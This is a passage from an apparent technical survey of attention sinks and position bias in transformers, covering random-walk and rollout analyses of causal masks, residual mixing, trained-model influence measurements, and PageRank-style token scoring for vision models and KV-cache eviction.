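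The prefix experiments fit this account, because every token of a prefix is a center node and the sink could form on any of them. Another experiment by Gu and colleagues also fits. They let each token attend only to a fixed window of preceding tokens, so late tokens could no longer attend to the first token of the text. The sink stayed on that first token, which is still the only center node, and did not move to the earliest token in the late tokens' window. When the window was small, however, no sink formed, although the first token was still the center node and still absorbing.

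#### One layer's weights and influence over many layers

Much of the disagreement comes from using "sink" for two different quantities. The usual measures of a sink are based on the attention weights in one layer, while the geometric results concern cumulative influence, which is how strongly the output at a late position depends on each input token after many layers.

Two layers of even causal attention over four tokens are enough to distinguish an attention sink from an absorbing state. In each layer, position 4 gives every token a weight of .25. Multiplying the two matrices gives position 4 a cumulative weight of .52 on position 1, .27 on position 2, .15 on position 3 and .06 on itself. The first token gains influence because positions 2 and 3 mix it into their own vectors in the first layer, before position 4 attends to them in the second. Neither layer gives the first token extra weight,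 so neither has a sink in the usual sense.

Chowdhury studies networks of this kind. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so each head attends about evenly. He finds that the influence of a single layer is flat and that the bias toward early tokens appears only from the second layer on. He confirmed the bias in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens by measuring how sensitive the last token's final vector was to each input vector. But by Gu and colleagues' measure, a head that attends evenly over 2,048 tokens gives the first token an average weight of only .004, far below their threshold of .3. The untrained model therefore has a strong bias toward early tokens in its cumulative influence but no attention sink.

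*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) is also about cumulative influence. It compares a version of rollout with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. A close match is evidence about how information spreads through the layers, but it does not explain why trained heads put most of their weight on one token.

#### What training and normalisation add

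The mask is in place from the first training step, but sinks develop during training. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. They formed later with a lower learning rate, and they disappeared when there was too little training data.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three learned parts of the model: a constant added to every query, the first layer's MLP (which transforms the vector that encodes the first position), and the matrix that produces the keys. Together they make the first key match almost any query. Disrupting any one of them weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another token, with the causal mask still in place.

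A common explanation for why training produces sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no visible token is relevant, so the head puts the excess on a token with little content, where it does no harm. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. In that model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. The model predicted text as well as one without the extra key, with a validation loss of 3.72 compared with 3.73.

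Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A head can then give every token a small weight. Since the weights no longer sum to one, they rescaled the rows, but only when computing the sink metric.

| Attention function | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
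| Sigmoid | .4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, with rows divided by their sums | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax, 1 billion parameters | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, 1 billion parameters | 2.5% | 3.10 |

This result is a problem for the center-node explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that the first token comes to dominate because softmax can never disconnect two tokens completely. A sigmoid can't either, since its weights are always above zero. All the sigmoid models have the same mask, graph and center node, yet sinks are common only when the rows sum to one. The theorem may still hold for cumulative influence, which the sink metric does not measure, but the graph doesn't determine whether a head puts a large weight on the first token.

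The models without sinks typically had attention weights that could be negative or did not have to sum to one, so their attention matrices were not transition matrices. For their measurement, Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid rows into probabilities. This made the first row (1, 0, 0, …) again, so the first position is absorbing even though fewer than one head in 200 has a sink.

In gated attention, a learned multiplier called a gate depends on the input and can shrink a head's output toward zero, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb unused attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* cites work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) as an example of an architecture with little or no sink. Those gated language models still use a causal mask, so they are further evidence that the mask alone does not produce a sink.

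But gating does not remove every kind of sink. Fesser and colleagues found that in vision transformers, gating eliminated the detected sinks that contributed almost nothing and increased the number that sent the same substantial update to many tokens. Their models have no causal mask, so it is unclear whether a gated language model would show the same shift.

#### Sinks without a mask or without softmax

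A causal mask is not necessary for a sink either, since bidirectional models also have sinks. Every token in these models can attend to every other, so masking does not favour any of them. In the image models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, Fesser and colleagues found that the classification token was the main sink in the early layers and that image patches took over in the deeper ones. In one version of DINOv2, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. Lee and colleagues found that the sink in a CLIP model changed position from one video frame to another.

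Evidence on the other side comes from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads a text from left to right and updates a running state instead of computing attention. Its output can still be written as a sum over earlier tokens, and the coefficients of that sum serve as a hidden attention matrix. These coefficients don't come from a softmax, and they can be negative. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adapted the sink metric to these matrices in Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The first token's score rose with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others.

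If this result is right, softmax normalisation is not necessary for a first-token sink. Mamba shares a causal transformer's left-to-right reading order, in which the first token's output depends on no other token. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, from almost any starting point, the other tokens' vectors converge to the first token's direction or its opposite. The proof treats the layers as a continuous process, and its main version assumes that all layers and channels share certain parameters. It concerns token vectors after many layers, so it is closer to the results on cumulative influence than to those on attention weights. The measurement covers single layers, but it comes from one trained model, with no untrained model for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of left-to-right reading from the effect of training.

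The mask helps explain where sinks form in language models. When Gu and colleagues trained a transformer with no positional encoding, 20% of its heads still had a sink on the first token. In that model, only the mask distinguishes positions. The first token receives nothing from other tokens through attention, so training can make its key and value a stable place for unused attention. The training data can override this advantage, as happened in the models with a fixed token in the second or third position.

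## Many layers and residual connections

In rollout, the walk uses a different attention matrix in each layer. These matrices generally have different eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so results for a single repeated matrix don't automatically carry over. In every layer of a causal model, however, the first position can attend only to itself.

### The first position in every layer

Position 1 is absorbing in every layer, so a walk that starts at the top layer and reaches position 1 stays there through all the layers below. The distribution (1, 0, …, 0) is therefore stationary for every layer, even if the layers' attention matrices differ in later rows.

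However, an extra layer doesn't always give the first token more weight. Suppose the first layer has the rows (.1, .9, 0) for position 2 and (.9, .05, .05) for position 3. After that layer, position 3 has a weight of .9 on the first token. If position 3 has the row (.05, .9, .05) in a second layer, its weight on the first token falls to .05 × 1 + .9 × .1 + .05 × .9 = .185, because most of its attention goes to position 2, which had a weight of only .1 on the first token. But the smallest first-token weight among all positions can never fall, since each new weight is a weighted average of the old ones.

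*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* gives a condition that rules out such drops. For every k, an earlier query must give the first k tokens at least as large a share of its attention as a later query does. The four-token matrix meets this condition, but the first layer in the example above doesn't, because position 2 gives the first token .1 and position 3 gives it .9. If every layer meets the condition, adding a layer cannot reduce the last position's total weight on the first k tokens.

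The paper checked the condition on matrices averaged over heads and texts. In models with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between query and key, at most one comparison in a million violated the condition. In models with RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys, about 0.42% did. Averaging smooths out the behaviour of individual heads, so the check doesn't show whether the condition holds for a single head on a single text.

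### Causal, sliding-window and prefix masks

In the long run, the collapse onto the first token happens even without that condition. Wu and colleagues prove this for networks made only of attention layers, under two assumptions. First, the query and key matrices can stretch a vector only up to a fixed limit, which is the same for all layers. Second, the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers accumulate, so the token vectors can't grow without limit. The attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least ε, where ε is positive and the same in every layer.

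To end at token j, the walk must stay at position j or later in every layer, because it can never move to a later position. Each row puts a weight of at least ε on each of the j − 1 positions before j, so the chance of staying there is at most 1 − (j − 1)ε per layer. The weight on every token after the first therefore shrinks exponentially with depth.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to sliding-window and prefix masks. Under a sliding-window mask of width w, each position can attend only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. The prefix mask is the one prefix language models use, here with a prefix of K tokens. In the table, n is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, C is a constant below 1, and r is (n − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up.

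| Mask | Where the walk ends | Upper bound on the weight on a later token j |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Position 1 | C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^(L−1) |
| Sliding window | Position 1 | C(1 − (j − 1)ε^r)^((L−1)/(2r)) |
| Prefix | Somewhere in positions 1 to K | C(1 − (j − K)ε)^(L−1), for j > K |

The number r is the fewest layers in which the walk can get from the last token to the first. Over a block of r layers, the walk gets from any position to any earlier one with probability at least ε^r, so the causal argument works for blocks instead of single layers. With 1,025 tokens and a window of 129, r is 8, so a model with fewer than eight layers can't carry information from the first token to the last. If attention is even within the window, the walk moves back 64 positions per layer on average and needs about 16 layers to get near the start.

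If we treat the whole prefix as one position, the first part of the proof for the prefix mask reduces to the causal case. Wu and colleagues also prove that each prefix token keeps at least some fixed positive share, however deep the network is. Suppose the prefix has two tokens, whose first-layer rows are (.6, .4) and (.3, .7). The walk takes its last step through that layer, so if it is already in the prefix by then, it ends at token 1 with probability between .3 and .6, whatever happened in the layers above. The learned weights therefore affect the shares within the prefix, whereas under a causal mask they affect only the speed of the collapse.

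These bounds prove that the collapse happens but give little indication of how soon. If attention is uniform over 2,048 tokens, ε is 1/2,048, and after 24 layers the causal bound still allows token 2 a weight of .99. In the sliding-window example, uniform attention makes ε^r about 10^−17.

### The exact collapse under even attention

Chowdhury calculates the collapse exactly for even attention. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, and let the walk start at the last token, where x = 1. In a very long text, one layer spreads the weight evenly, with a density of 1 everywhere. To end at x after two layers, the walk must first land at some point z between x and 1, and from there it lands at x with a density of 1/z. Integrating 1/z from x to 1 gives ln(1/x). Repeating this step gives the density after L layers:

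(ln 1/x)^(L−1) / (L − 1)!

Integrating the density from 0 to .1 gives the first tenth of the text's share as .1 × (1 + ln 10 + (ln 10)²/2 + …), with one term in the brackets for each layer. The same calculation gives the share of the last half.

| Layers | First tenth of the text | Last half of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6% |

The density applies while the walk is still far from the first token. After L layers, the walk's typical relative position is about e^(−L). In a text of 2,048 tokens, this falls below the first token's share of the length after about eight layers. Beyond that, Chowdhury's exact formula for a finite text is more useful. When attention is even in every layer and L is large, the formula gives the first token a weight of about 1 − (n − 1)/2^L. With 2,048 tokens and 24 layers, only about .0001 of the weight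 remains outside position 1, although the general bound allows token 2 alone a weight of .99.

### Penalties for distance

Many models favour nearby tokens, which slows the walk's progress toward the start. ALiBi does this directly by multiplying the weight on a token d positions back by e^(−md) before normalisation, where m is the penalty per token of distance. Over several layers, every path to a token d positions back covers the same total distance and so carries the same penalty. But the number of paths grows with depth. Over three layers, there are 3 paths to the previous token and 15 to the token four positions back.

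Wu and colleagues use this count to estimate the weight on a token d positions back. Up to constant factors, the estimate is e^(−md) times the number of paths, which is the binomial coefficient "L − 1 + d choose d". It peaks near d = (L − 1)/(e^m − 1). With the m of about .223 used in their experiments, the peak is 4 tokens back for two layers and 92 tokens back for 24 layers. In a short text, the peak for a deep enough model would therefore be at the beginning. The constant factors could distort the profile, so the peak's estimated location is only a guide. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified version of RoPE, whose penalty grows more slowly.

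Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of depth in trained attention-only networks. Each network received eight labelled items and had to output the label of the one that matched a query. During training, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, they placed identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the earlier or the later one was correct. Deeper networks were more biased toward the earlier position, with or without positional encoding. ALiBi-style penalties and RoPE both reduced the bias, but ALiBi-style penalties reduced it more. After training, the bias therefore still runs in the direction the theory predicts, at least in small networks of the kind it describes.

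### The residual path makes the walk lazy

With the residual path included, the walk's transition matrix is (1 − λ)I + λA. In each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability 1 − λ and takes an attention step with probability λ. Probability theorists call this a lazy walk.

For a single matrix A, making the chain lazy slows it down but doesn't change its stationary distributions. One lazy step turns a distribution π over positions into (1 − λ)π + λπA, and for any λ above zero, this equals π exactly when πA = π. The average time to absorption becomes 1/λ times as long. From position 4 of the four-token example, it rises from 1.56 steps to 3.1 when λ is one half. When the layers have different matrices, (1, 0, …, 0) is still stationary for each of them, with or without the residual path.

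However, the speed matters a lot over a fixed number of layers. The following table assumes 24 layers that all use the four-token matrix, with the walk starting at position 4.

| λ | Average number of attention steps | Chance of still being outside position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | less than 10^−16 |
| .5 | 12 | .00002 |
| .1 | 2.4 | .21 |
| .02 | .48 | .75 |

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that the mixed product is an average over coin flips, one per layer, that decide whether the walk takes an attention step at that layer or stays put. In the example, depth therefore matters mainly through the sum of the λ values, which is the average number of attention steps. With λ = .1, the sum is 2.4, and dividing it among more and more layers raises the chance of being outside position 1 only from .205 to .216.

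A 2026 paper by Huan and Yuan studies this limit of many small steps using adjoint sensitivity, which traces influence backwards from the output. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the paper's simulations use the same uniform attention matrix throughout, with 48 positions and vectors of only four numbers. They include no comparison between the predicted profiles and influence measured in trained language models.

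#### A peak at the end of the text

A lazy walk can also end where it started, which gives the last token weight that uniform attention alone would not. In Chowdhury's formula with residual connections, the last token has a separate spike of (1 − λ)^L, and the rest of the weight follows a mixture of the densities for 1 to L layers. The spike and the rise toward the first token make the profile U-shaped.

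A U-shaped plot doesn't imply that the last token has much of the total influence, because the spike there may be tall compared with its neighbours and still have almost no weight. With 24 layers, the spike has a weight of .08 if λ is .1, but only 6 × 10^−8 if λ is .5. In a text of 2,048 tokens, even this tiny spike is about 85 times as high as the weight on the token before it. Chowdhury plots the profiles on a logarithmic scale, where such a spike is easy to see.

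He compared the formula with the sensitivities he measured in the untrained Qwen2 model, and the two rankings of positions had a correlation of .99. Part of this close match comes from fitting λ, which is a free parameter in the formula. Removing RoPE barely changed the ranking (the correlation was again .99), because rotating random vectors doesn't change how they are distributed. After training, the U-shape remained, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. The trained model also had narrow peaks where one document ended and another began, which the theory doesn't predict.

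Chowdhury argues that this profile underlies the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near either end. Wu and colleagues found that their small networks had U-shaped accuracy only when the correct answers in training were concentrated at both ends, which suggests that the training data also matters. The first finding concerns an input's effect on the output and the second concerns accuracy. These can differ because an input can strongly affect a model's output without helping it answer correctly.

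A causal mask and a residual path do not guarantee a U-shaped position bias either. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* gives a three-token counterexample in which token 3 gives most of its attention to token 2, and token 2 gives nearly all of its attention to itself. In the limit of many small steps with a total mixing of 2, token 2, the middle token, holds 84% of the weight.

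### When the walk collapses at infinite depth

The same paper proves a result for infinitely deep networks whose mixing weights λ_1, λ_2, … vary from layer to layer. If the sum of these mixing weights is infinite, every position's weight on the first token approaches 1. If the sum is finite, every position keeps a positive weight on itself, so no later position's weight on the first token approaches 1.

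The assumptions are close to those of Wu and colleagues. The query and key matrices must stay bounded, the positional penalties within a row must not differ by more than a fixed amount, and the value matrices must not stretch the vectors too much in total. These conditions again ensure that every visible token gets a weight of at least ε in every layer. Layer t then multiplies the chance of being outside position 1 by at most 1 − ελ_t, and the product of these factors goes to zero if the sum of the mixing weights λ_t is infinite. Conversely, a position's weight on itself in layer t is at least 1 − (1 − ε)λ_t, and the product of these bounds stays above zero if the sum is finite.

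Two tokens are enough to compare the cases. Suppose the second token always gives half its attention to the first.

| Mixing weight in layer t | Sum over all layers | Second token's weight on itself after L layers | After 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/(t + 1) | Infinite | 1/(L + 1) | .04 |
| 2/(t + 1)² | Finite | (L + 2)/(2L + 2) | .52 |

The mixing weights approach zero in both cases, but only in the second do they shrink fast enough to prevent collapse. Any constant λ above zero, however small, has an infinite sum over the layers and so leads to collapse. A residual path of fixed strength therefore only delays the collapse in Wu and colleagues' result, which is the case λ = 1.

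The equivalence between collapse and an infinite sum of mixing weights depends on the minimum weight ε, which keeps attention to the first token from fading with depth. One counterexample in the paper has no residual path, so the mixing weights have an infinite sum. The second token gives the first a weight of 1/4 in the first layer and 1/8 in the next, and the weight keeps halving with each layer after that. The second token's weight on itself, multiplied across layers, therefore never falls below about .58, and the tokens don't collapse.

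The theorem gives no yes-or-no answer for a real model, because any finite number of layers has a finite sum, and the measured mixing weights could be the start of either a convergent or a divergent series. The bound for finite depth doesn't settle the matter either. With 256 tokens, ε is at most 1/256. For 32 layers with λ = ½, the total mixing is 16, so the bound on the second token's weight is at least e^(−16/256) ≈ 0.94. Total mixing, not the number of layers alone, still determines how far the walk gets, but finding how far it gets in a given model requires calculating the rollout.

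### A test on trained models

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* compares three versions of rollout in ten trained language models with 28 to 80 layers. Five of the models use ALiBi and five use RoPE. The paper runs each model on three datasets, with every text cut to 256 tokens, which gives 30 combinations of model and dataset. Within each combination, the three versions use the same attention matrices and differ only in λ, which is 1, ½ or a value measured separately in each layer.

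The measured λ depends on the lengths of three quantities: the residual stream before the attention layer, the attention output, and their sum. In words, it is

(length of the sum + length of the attention output − length of the old stream) / (2 × length of the sum)

This is a Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result between contributors. It averages the length the attention output adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. If the old stream has length 4 and the attention output has length 3 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 5 and λ is (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = .4. If the attention output has length 1 and points in the opposite direction to the old stream, the sum has length 3 and λ is zero. The rollout treats the layer as if it had done nothing, although attention shortened the stream by a quarter.

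The target is gradient influence, which is how strongly a very small change in each input vector affects the probability of the model's predicted next token. The paper averages it over the texts and scales the results to sum to one. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between this profile and the rollout from the last position. This distance is how far, on average, weight has to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

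| Texts | Model | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, all three datasets | Mean of ten models | .62 | .60 | .09 |
| 256 tokens, web pages | falcon-rw-7b (ALiBi) | .66 | .63 | .03 |
| 256 tokens, web pages | mpt-7b (ALiBi) | .62 | .58 | .15 |
| 256 tokens, web pages | qwen2.5-72b (RoPE) | .60 | .60 | .12 |
| 2,048 tokens, Wikipedia | mpt-7b (ALiBi) | .46 | .18 | .16 |
| 2,048 tokens, Wikipedia | bloom-7b1 (ALiBi) | .45 | .15 | .14 |
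| 2,048 tokens, Wikipedia | qwen2.5-32b (RoPE) | .76 | .74 | .06 |

The measured λ gives the closest match in all 30 combinations. On the short texts, standard rollout with λ = ½ is almost as far off as rollout without a residual path, because both put nearly all their weight on the first token. On the longer texts, the walk has further to go to reach the first token, and λ = ½ does almost as well as the measured values for two of the shallower ALiBi models. So λ = ½ is a poor choice for a deep model on a short text, but not always in other cases.

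A collapsed profile is also easy to beat. If all the rollout's weight is on the first token, its distance from the target equals the target's average position, so a distance of .62 means that measured influence lies on average about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile has an average position of 50%, so its mean distance would be at least about .12. None of the three versions is a flat profile, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement from .62 to .09 comes from predicting the shape and how much from not collapsing.

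The good match also depends partly on how one measures λ, since there is no single measure of the residual path's strength. A simpler definition divides the length of the attention output by the sum of its length and that of the old stream. On the web pages, this definition raises the mean distance from .10 to .24. For qwen2.5-72b, the distance rises from .12 to .48, but for three of the five ALiBi models the simpler definition gives a closer match.

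#### Limits of the influence measure

Gradient influence has limits as a target. It measures the effect of very small changes, which can be quite different from the effect of removing a token. When a model gives its prediction a probability near 1, small changes to any input barely change that probability, even if the prediction depends on that input. Texts with large gradients also count for more, because the averaging comes before the scaling.

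As a check, the paper replaced one input vector at a time with zeros and recorded the change in the predicted token's score. The mean distances to this blank-out profile were .64 for λ = 1, .63 for λ = ½ and .10 for the measured λ, nearly the same as before. The two influence profiles differed from each other by .06 on average. The match was looser for the two largest models, with distances of .17 for bloom-176b and .20 for qwen2.5-72b. Blanking out a token removes it completely, but the zero vector is an unusual input, which may cause some of the change in score.

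A further experiment multiplied every layer's attention output by .8 or 1.2 in six models. This changes λ by an amount that follows from the formula, so the rollout can predict how influence will shift. It predicted the direction correctly for the first 26 and last 26 tokens in all 24 comparisons, though in four of them the measured change was too small to rule out zero. The predicted changes were generally too large. For mpt-7b with a factor of .8, the rollout predicted that the last 26 tokens' share of influence would rise by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. The rollout used the original attention matrices, while in the altered model each layer also changed the attention of the layers above it.

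#### Matrices without learned content

For the ALiBi models, the paper sets the query-key part of each score to zero and keeps only the mask and the distance penalties, which favour nearby tokens. The resulting matrices have no learned sinks, yet the rollout matches measured influence, with distances of .02 to .15 on the web pages. The rise of influence toward the start of the text can therefore come from the mask and the depth of the model, without any head that puts a large weight on the first token. The RoPE models don't provide the same evidence because their matrices keep learned content, including the value vectors. Removing the queries and keys from these models would also remove the positional information.

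The ALiBi result doesn't make the profile independent of training, however. Chowdhury objects that calling the profile architectural is partly circular, because the mixing weights come from trained networks. Sinks could also affect the result through the measured mixing weights λ, even though the matrices contain no sinks. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a small value vector adds little to the residual stream, which tends to lower the layer's λ.

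The match also concerns averages over many texts. With content removed and λ averaged, the rollout for an ALiBi model is the same for every text of a given length, so position 40 gets the same score whether the token there is a name or a comma.

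## Random walks with restarts: TokenRank and PageRank scores

PageRank's restarts keep a random walk from getting stuck. The method imagines a web surfer who usually follows a random link on the current page but sometimes jumps to a page chosen at random. On an attention matrix, the walk takes an ordinary attention step with probability α, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a position drawn from a restart distribution u. The scores are the distribution that one more step leaves unchanged:

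π = (1−α)u + απA

In the original PageRank, u gives every page the same probability. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes the personalised version, where u can give some states more probability than others or give all of it to one state.

### What a restart guarantees

If the walk restarts with probability 1−α at a uniformly chosen one of n positions, every entry of the transition matrix is at least (1−α)/n, so the walk can get from any position to any other in one step. *Text Information Aggregation with Centrality Attention* (2020), which scores words by an eigenvector of a matrix of connections, relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem. If all entries of a matrix are positive, the theorem guarantees exactly one eigenvector (up to scale) whose entries are all positive. A causal attention matrix has zeros above the diagonal, so it doesn't meet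 this condition until restarts make those entries positive.

Kim and Park prove in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) that the scores are unique for any other restart distribution too. If two distributions satisfied the equation, their difference d would satisfy d = αdA. Multiplying by A can't increase the sum of the absolute values of d's entries, so that sum would be at most α times itself. Since α < 1, d must be zero. Every position with a restart probability above zero also gets a positive score, because its score is at least (1−α)u_j.

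Substituting the equation into itself gives

π = (1−α)(u + αuA + α²uA² + …)

PageRank is therefore a mixture of walks of different lengths, in which longer walks have less weight (*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, 2026). With the usual α of 0.85, walks of zero steps get 15% of the weight, walks of one step get 13%, and all longer walks together get 72%.

For the four-token matrix with a uniform restart, each position receives .15/4 = .0375 from restarts. The last column gives π_4 = .0375 + .85 × .1π_4, so π_4 is .041. Solving the other columns from right to left gives the scores (.85, .06, .05, .04). All four tokens now have distinct scores, but the first still has 85% of the total.

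Restarts make the first position's score depend on how much attention later positions give it. In a text of 1,000 tokens with α = .85, the score is about .77 if every later position gives the first a weight of .6, and about .05 if every later position gives it .01. Without restarts, the score would be 1 in both cases. However, the chance of leaving the first position is now (1−α)(n−1)/n, which depends only on the text length n and the analyst's choice of α, not on anything the model has learned.

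### Tests on vision models

Erel and colleagues compared TokenRank with column sums, its one-step counterpart, in three tests on image models. In the first, they scored every image patch in every layer and head, then trained a linear classifier to identify each image's class from these scores alone. The images came from Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes.

| Scores given to the classifier | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
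|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from a random token | 66.78% | 67.60% | 59.87% |
| Attention from the centre patch | 65.81% | 79.01% | 69.96% |
| Column sums | 75.52% | 91.34% | 75.80% |
| TokenRank | 77.50% | 93.27% | 76.13% |
| Attention from the classification token | 79.92% | 95.11% | 74.90% |

TokenRank beat column sums on all three models, by about two percentage points on the two DINO models and by 0.3 on CLIP. On the DINO models, the classification token's row of the attention matrix did even better. Erel and colleagues treat that row as an upper bound because the token is trained to collect information about the whole image.

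The second test measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the highest-ranked tokens. Erel and colleagues masked tokens in order of their scores and recorded how fast classification accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet images. The result is the area under the accuracy curve relative to the model's original accuracy, so lower is better. On DINOv2, TokenRank's result was .64, compared with .71 for column sums and .89 for a random order. Its advantage over column sums was smaller on DINOv1 (.44 against .47), CLIP (.46 against .49) and supervised vision transformers (.26 against .27).

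The masking experiment never masked the classification token or DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra tokens that hold no part of the image. The classification token ranked first in almost every head and layer, and masking it makes accuracy collapse, which leaves little room to compare methods. The experiment therefore compares rankings of image patches and gives little evidence of how TokenRank handles the tokens that receive the most attention. It also masked tokens only in the first half of the layers.

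The third test used self-attention guidance, a method that finds important regions of a developing image from column sums and uses those regions to steer the generator. Replacing column sums with TokenRank lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 52.48 to 50.14. The generator had an even lower distance without guidance, 45.77, but its images had a worse inception score, another measure of quality.

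#### Pruning tokens with the same walk

Wang, Dedhia and Jha (2023) had used the same calculation two years earlier in *Zero-TPrune*, a token-pruning method that speeds up vision transformers by discarding unimportant patches without retraining. They call their ranking Weighted Page Rank, but it has no restarts. It repeatedly multiplies a starting row of scores by the attention matrix, for 30 steps in the first three layers, 5 in the middle layers and 1 in the last three, which they found was enough for the scores to settle.

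In the last three layers, the ranking therefore amounts to weighted column sums. For image classification, the classification token starts with √N times the weight of any other token, where N is the number of tokens. With 197 tokens, it starts with about 7% of the total weight. The starting weights affect the ranking after one step but not after many.

In some heads, the scores were concentrated on patches at the edge of the image or were almost uniform. Wang and colleagues exclude a head when the variance of its scores falls outside a chosen range. They also found that background patches could score higher than patches of the main object, so they remove near-duplicate patches before pruning by importance.

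On the DeiT-S model, the walk-based ranking raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.6% at the same computing budget, and the other parts of the method brought it to 79.4%. The unpruned model reached 79.8% but needed about 50% more computation. The method lost its advantage over rival methods when pruning halved the computation of large models.

#### Why the results don't carry over to causal models

All these models have bidirectional attention, so column sums and TokenRank both compare tokens that the same number of queries can see.

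On a single causal matrix without restarts, TokenRank is always (1, 0, …, 0), so a classifier trained on it could do no better than chance. In the masking test, every token after the first would tie at zero. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) averages TokenRank over heads, which would give the same vector for any image generator with a causal mask.

With restarts, a causal model's scores do vary between texts, but they also depend on position.

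### The position-only baseline

The even head, in which position i gives each visible position a weight of 1/i, shows how much of a score comes from position alone. With a uniform restart, the score of position j is

π_j = (1−α)/n + α(π_j/j + π_(j+1)/(j+1) + … + π_n/n)

The equation for position j + 1 is the same except that it lacks the term π_j/j. Subtracting it leaves π_j − π_(j+1) = απ_j/j, or

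π_(j+1) = π_j(1 − α/j)

With α = .85, position 2 therefore gets 15% of the first position's score, position 3 gets 57.5% of position 2's, and position 4 gets 72% of position 3's. For four tokens, the scores are (.77, .12, .07, .05). The first token holds 77% of the total although no query puts more weight on it than on any other visible token. In the four-token example where the queries put much more weight on the first token, it holds 85%, only 8 percentage points more.

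The scores fall roughly as j^(−α) far from the start, so a position ten times further into the text scores about a seventh as much. The table gives the shares for 1,000 tokens with even attention.

| Position | Column sum, as a share of the total | PageRank with α = .85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .75% | 33% |
| 2 | .65% | 5.0% |
| 10 | .47% | .82% |
| 100 | .23% | .11% |
| 1,000 | .0001% | .015% |

Column sums are also higher for early tokens, but the first position's sum is only slightly higher than the second's. PageRank increases the first position's share more than forty-fold, because most walks move back toward the start several times before they restart. Restarts raise the score of the last token, which only one query can attend to.

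The first token's share shrinks very slowly with text length. For long texts it is approximately .93 × n^(−.15), so it halves only when the text is about a hundred times longer. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it is still 17%.

A PageRank score on a causal matrix should therefore be compared with this baseline at the same sequence length, because the mask and the restarts alone may explain an early token's high score.

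### Choosing α and the restart distribution

A lower α reduces the position bias by shortening the walk, which averages α/(1−α) attention steps between restarts. It also leaves less weight on walks of two or more steps, whose share is α².

| α | Average steps | Weight on two or more steps | First token, four-token example | First token, even attention over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 1 | 25% | 56% | 2.8% |
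| .75 | 3 | 56% | 76% | 16% |
| .85 | 5.7 | 72% | 85% | 33% |
| .95 | 19 | 90% | 95% | 69% |
| .99 | 99 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

At α = .5, the bias on a long text is small, but three quarters of the weight comes from walks of zero or one step, which give little more than the restart distribution and a weighted column sum. At α = .99, almost all the weight comes from indirect attention, but most of it has ended up at the first token.

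Changing the restart distribution doesn't avoid this trade-off. For even attention and any u, the same subtraction gives

π_j − π_(j+1) = (1−α)(u_j − u_(j+1)) + απ_j/j

Where neighbouring positions have equal restart probabilities, the scores fall at the same rate as before. If every restart goes to the last of 1,000 tokens, the first token's share drops only from 33% to 28%. If restarts are twice as likely to land on each of the most recent 250 tokens as on each earlier one, the share drops to 32%.

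At α = .85, no restart distribution can make all the baseline scores equal. If they were equal, attention alone would bring the first of 1,000 tokens .85 × 7.49 = 6.4 times its equal share, so its restart probability would have to be negative. Equal scores are possible only if α is at most 1/7.49, or about .13, and then walks of more than one step contribute hardly any of the weight.

### Ranking cached tokens in language models

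Kim and Park's method, PRKV, uses PageRank to rank tokens in a causal language model and decide which ones to keep in the KV cache. This cache stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. Eviction methods save memory by deleting the vectors of tokens that the model is unlikely to need.

In its main form, PRKV doesn't run the walk on the whole text:

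1. It takes the most recent 64 or 128 tokens and adds one landmark from each block of 64 earlier tokens. The landmark is the token whose key differs most in direction from the average key.
2. It computes attention among these selected tokens, with a causal mask, and uses the result as the transition matrix.
3. It gives the most recent quarter of them twice the restart probability of the others.
4. It starts from the restart distribution and applies the PageRank equation three times with α = .85.
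5. It adds a small constant to each score, multiplies the result by the length of the token's value vector and keeps the highest-ranking tokens. It always keeps the first four tokens of the text, as sinks.

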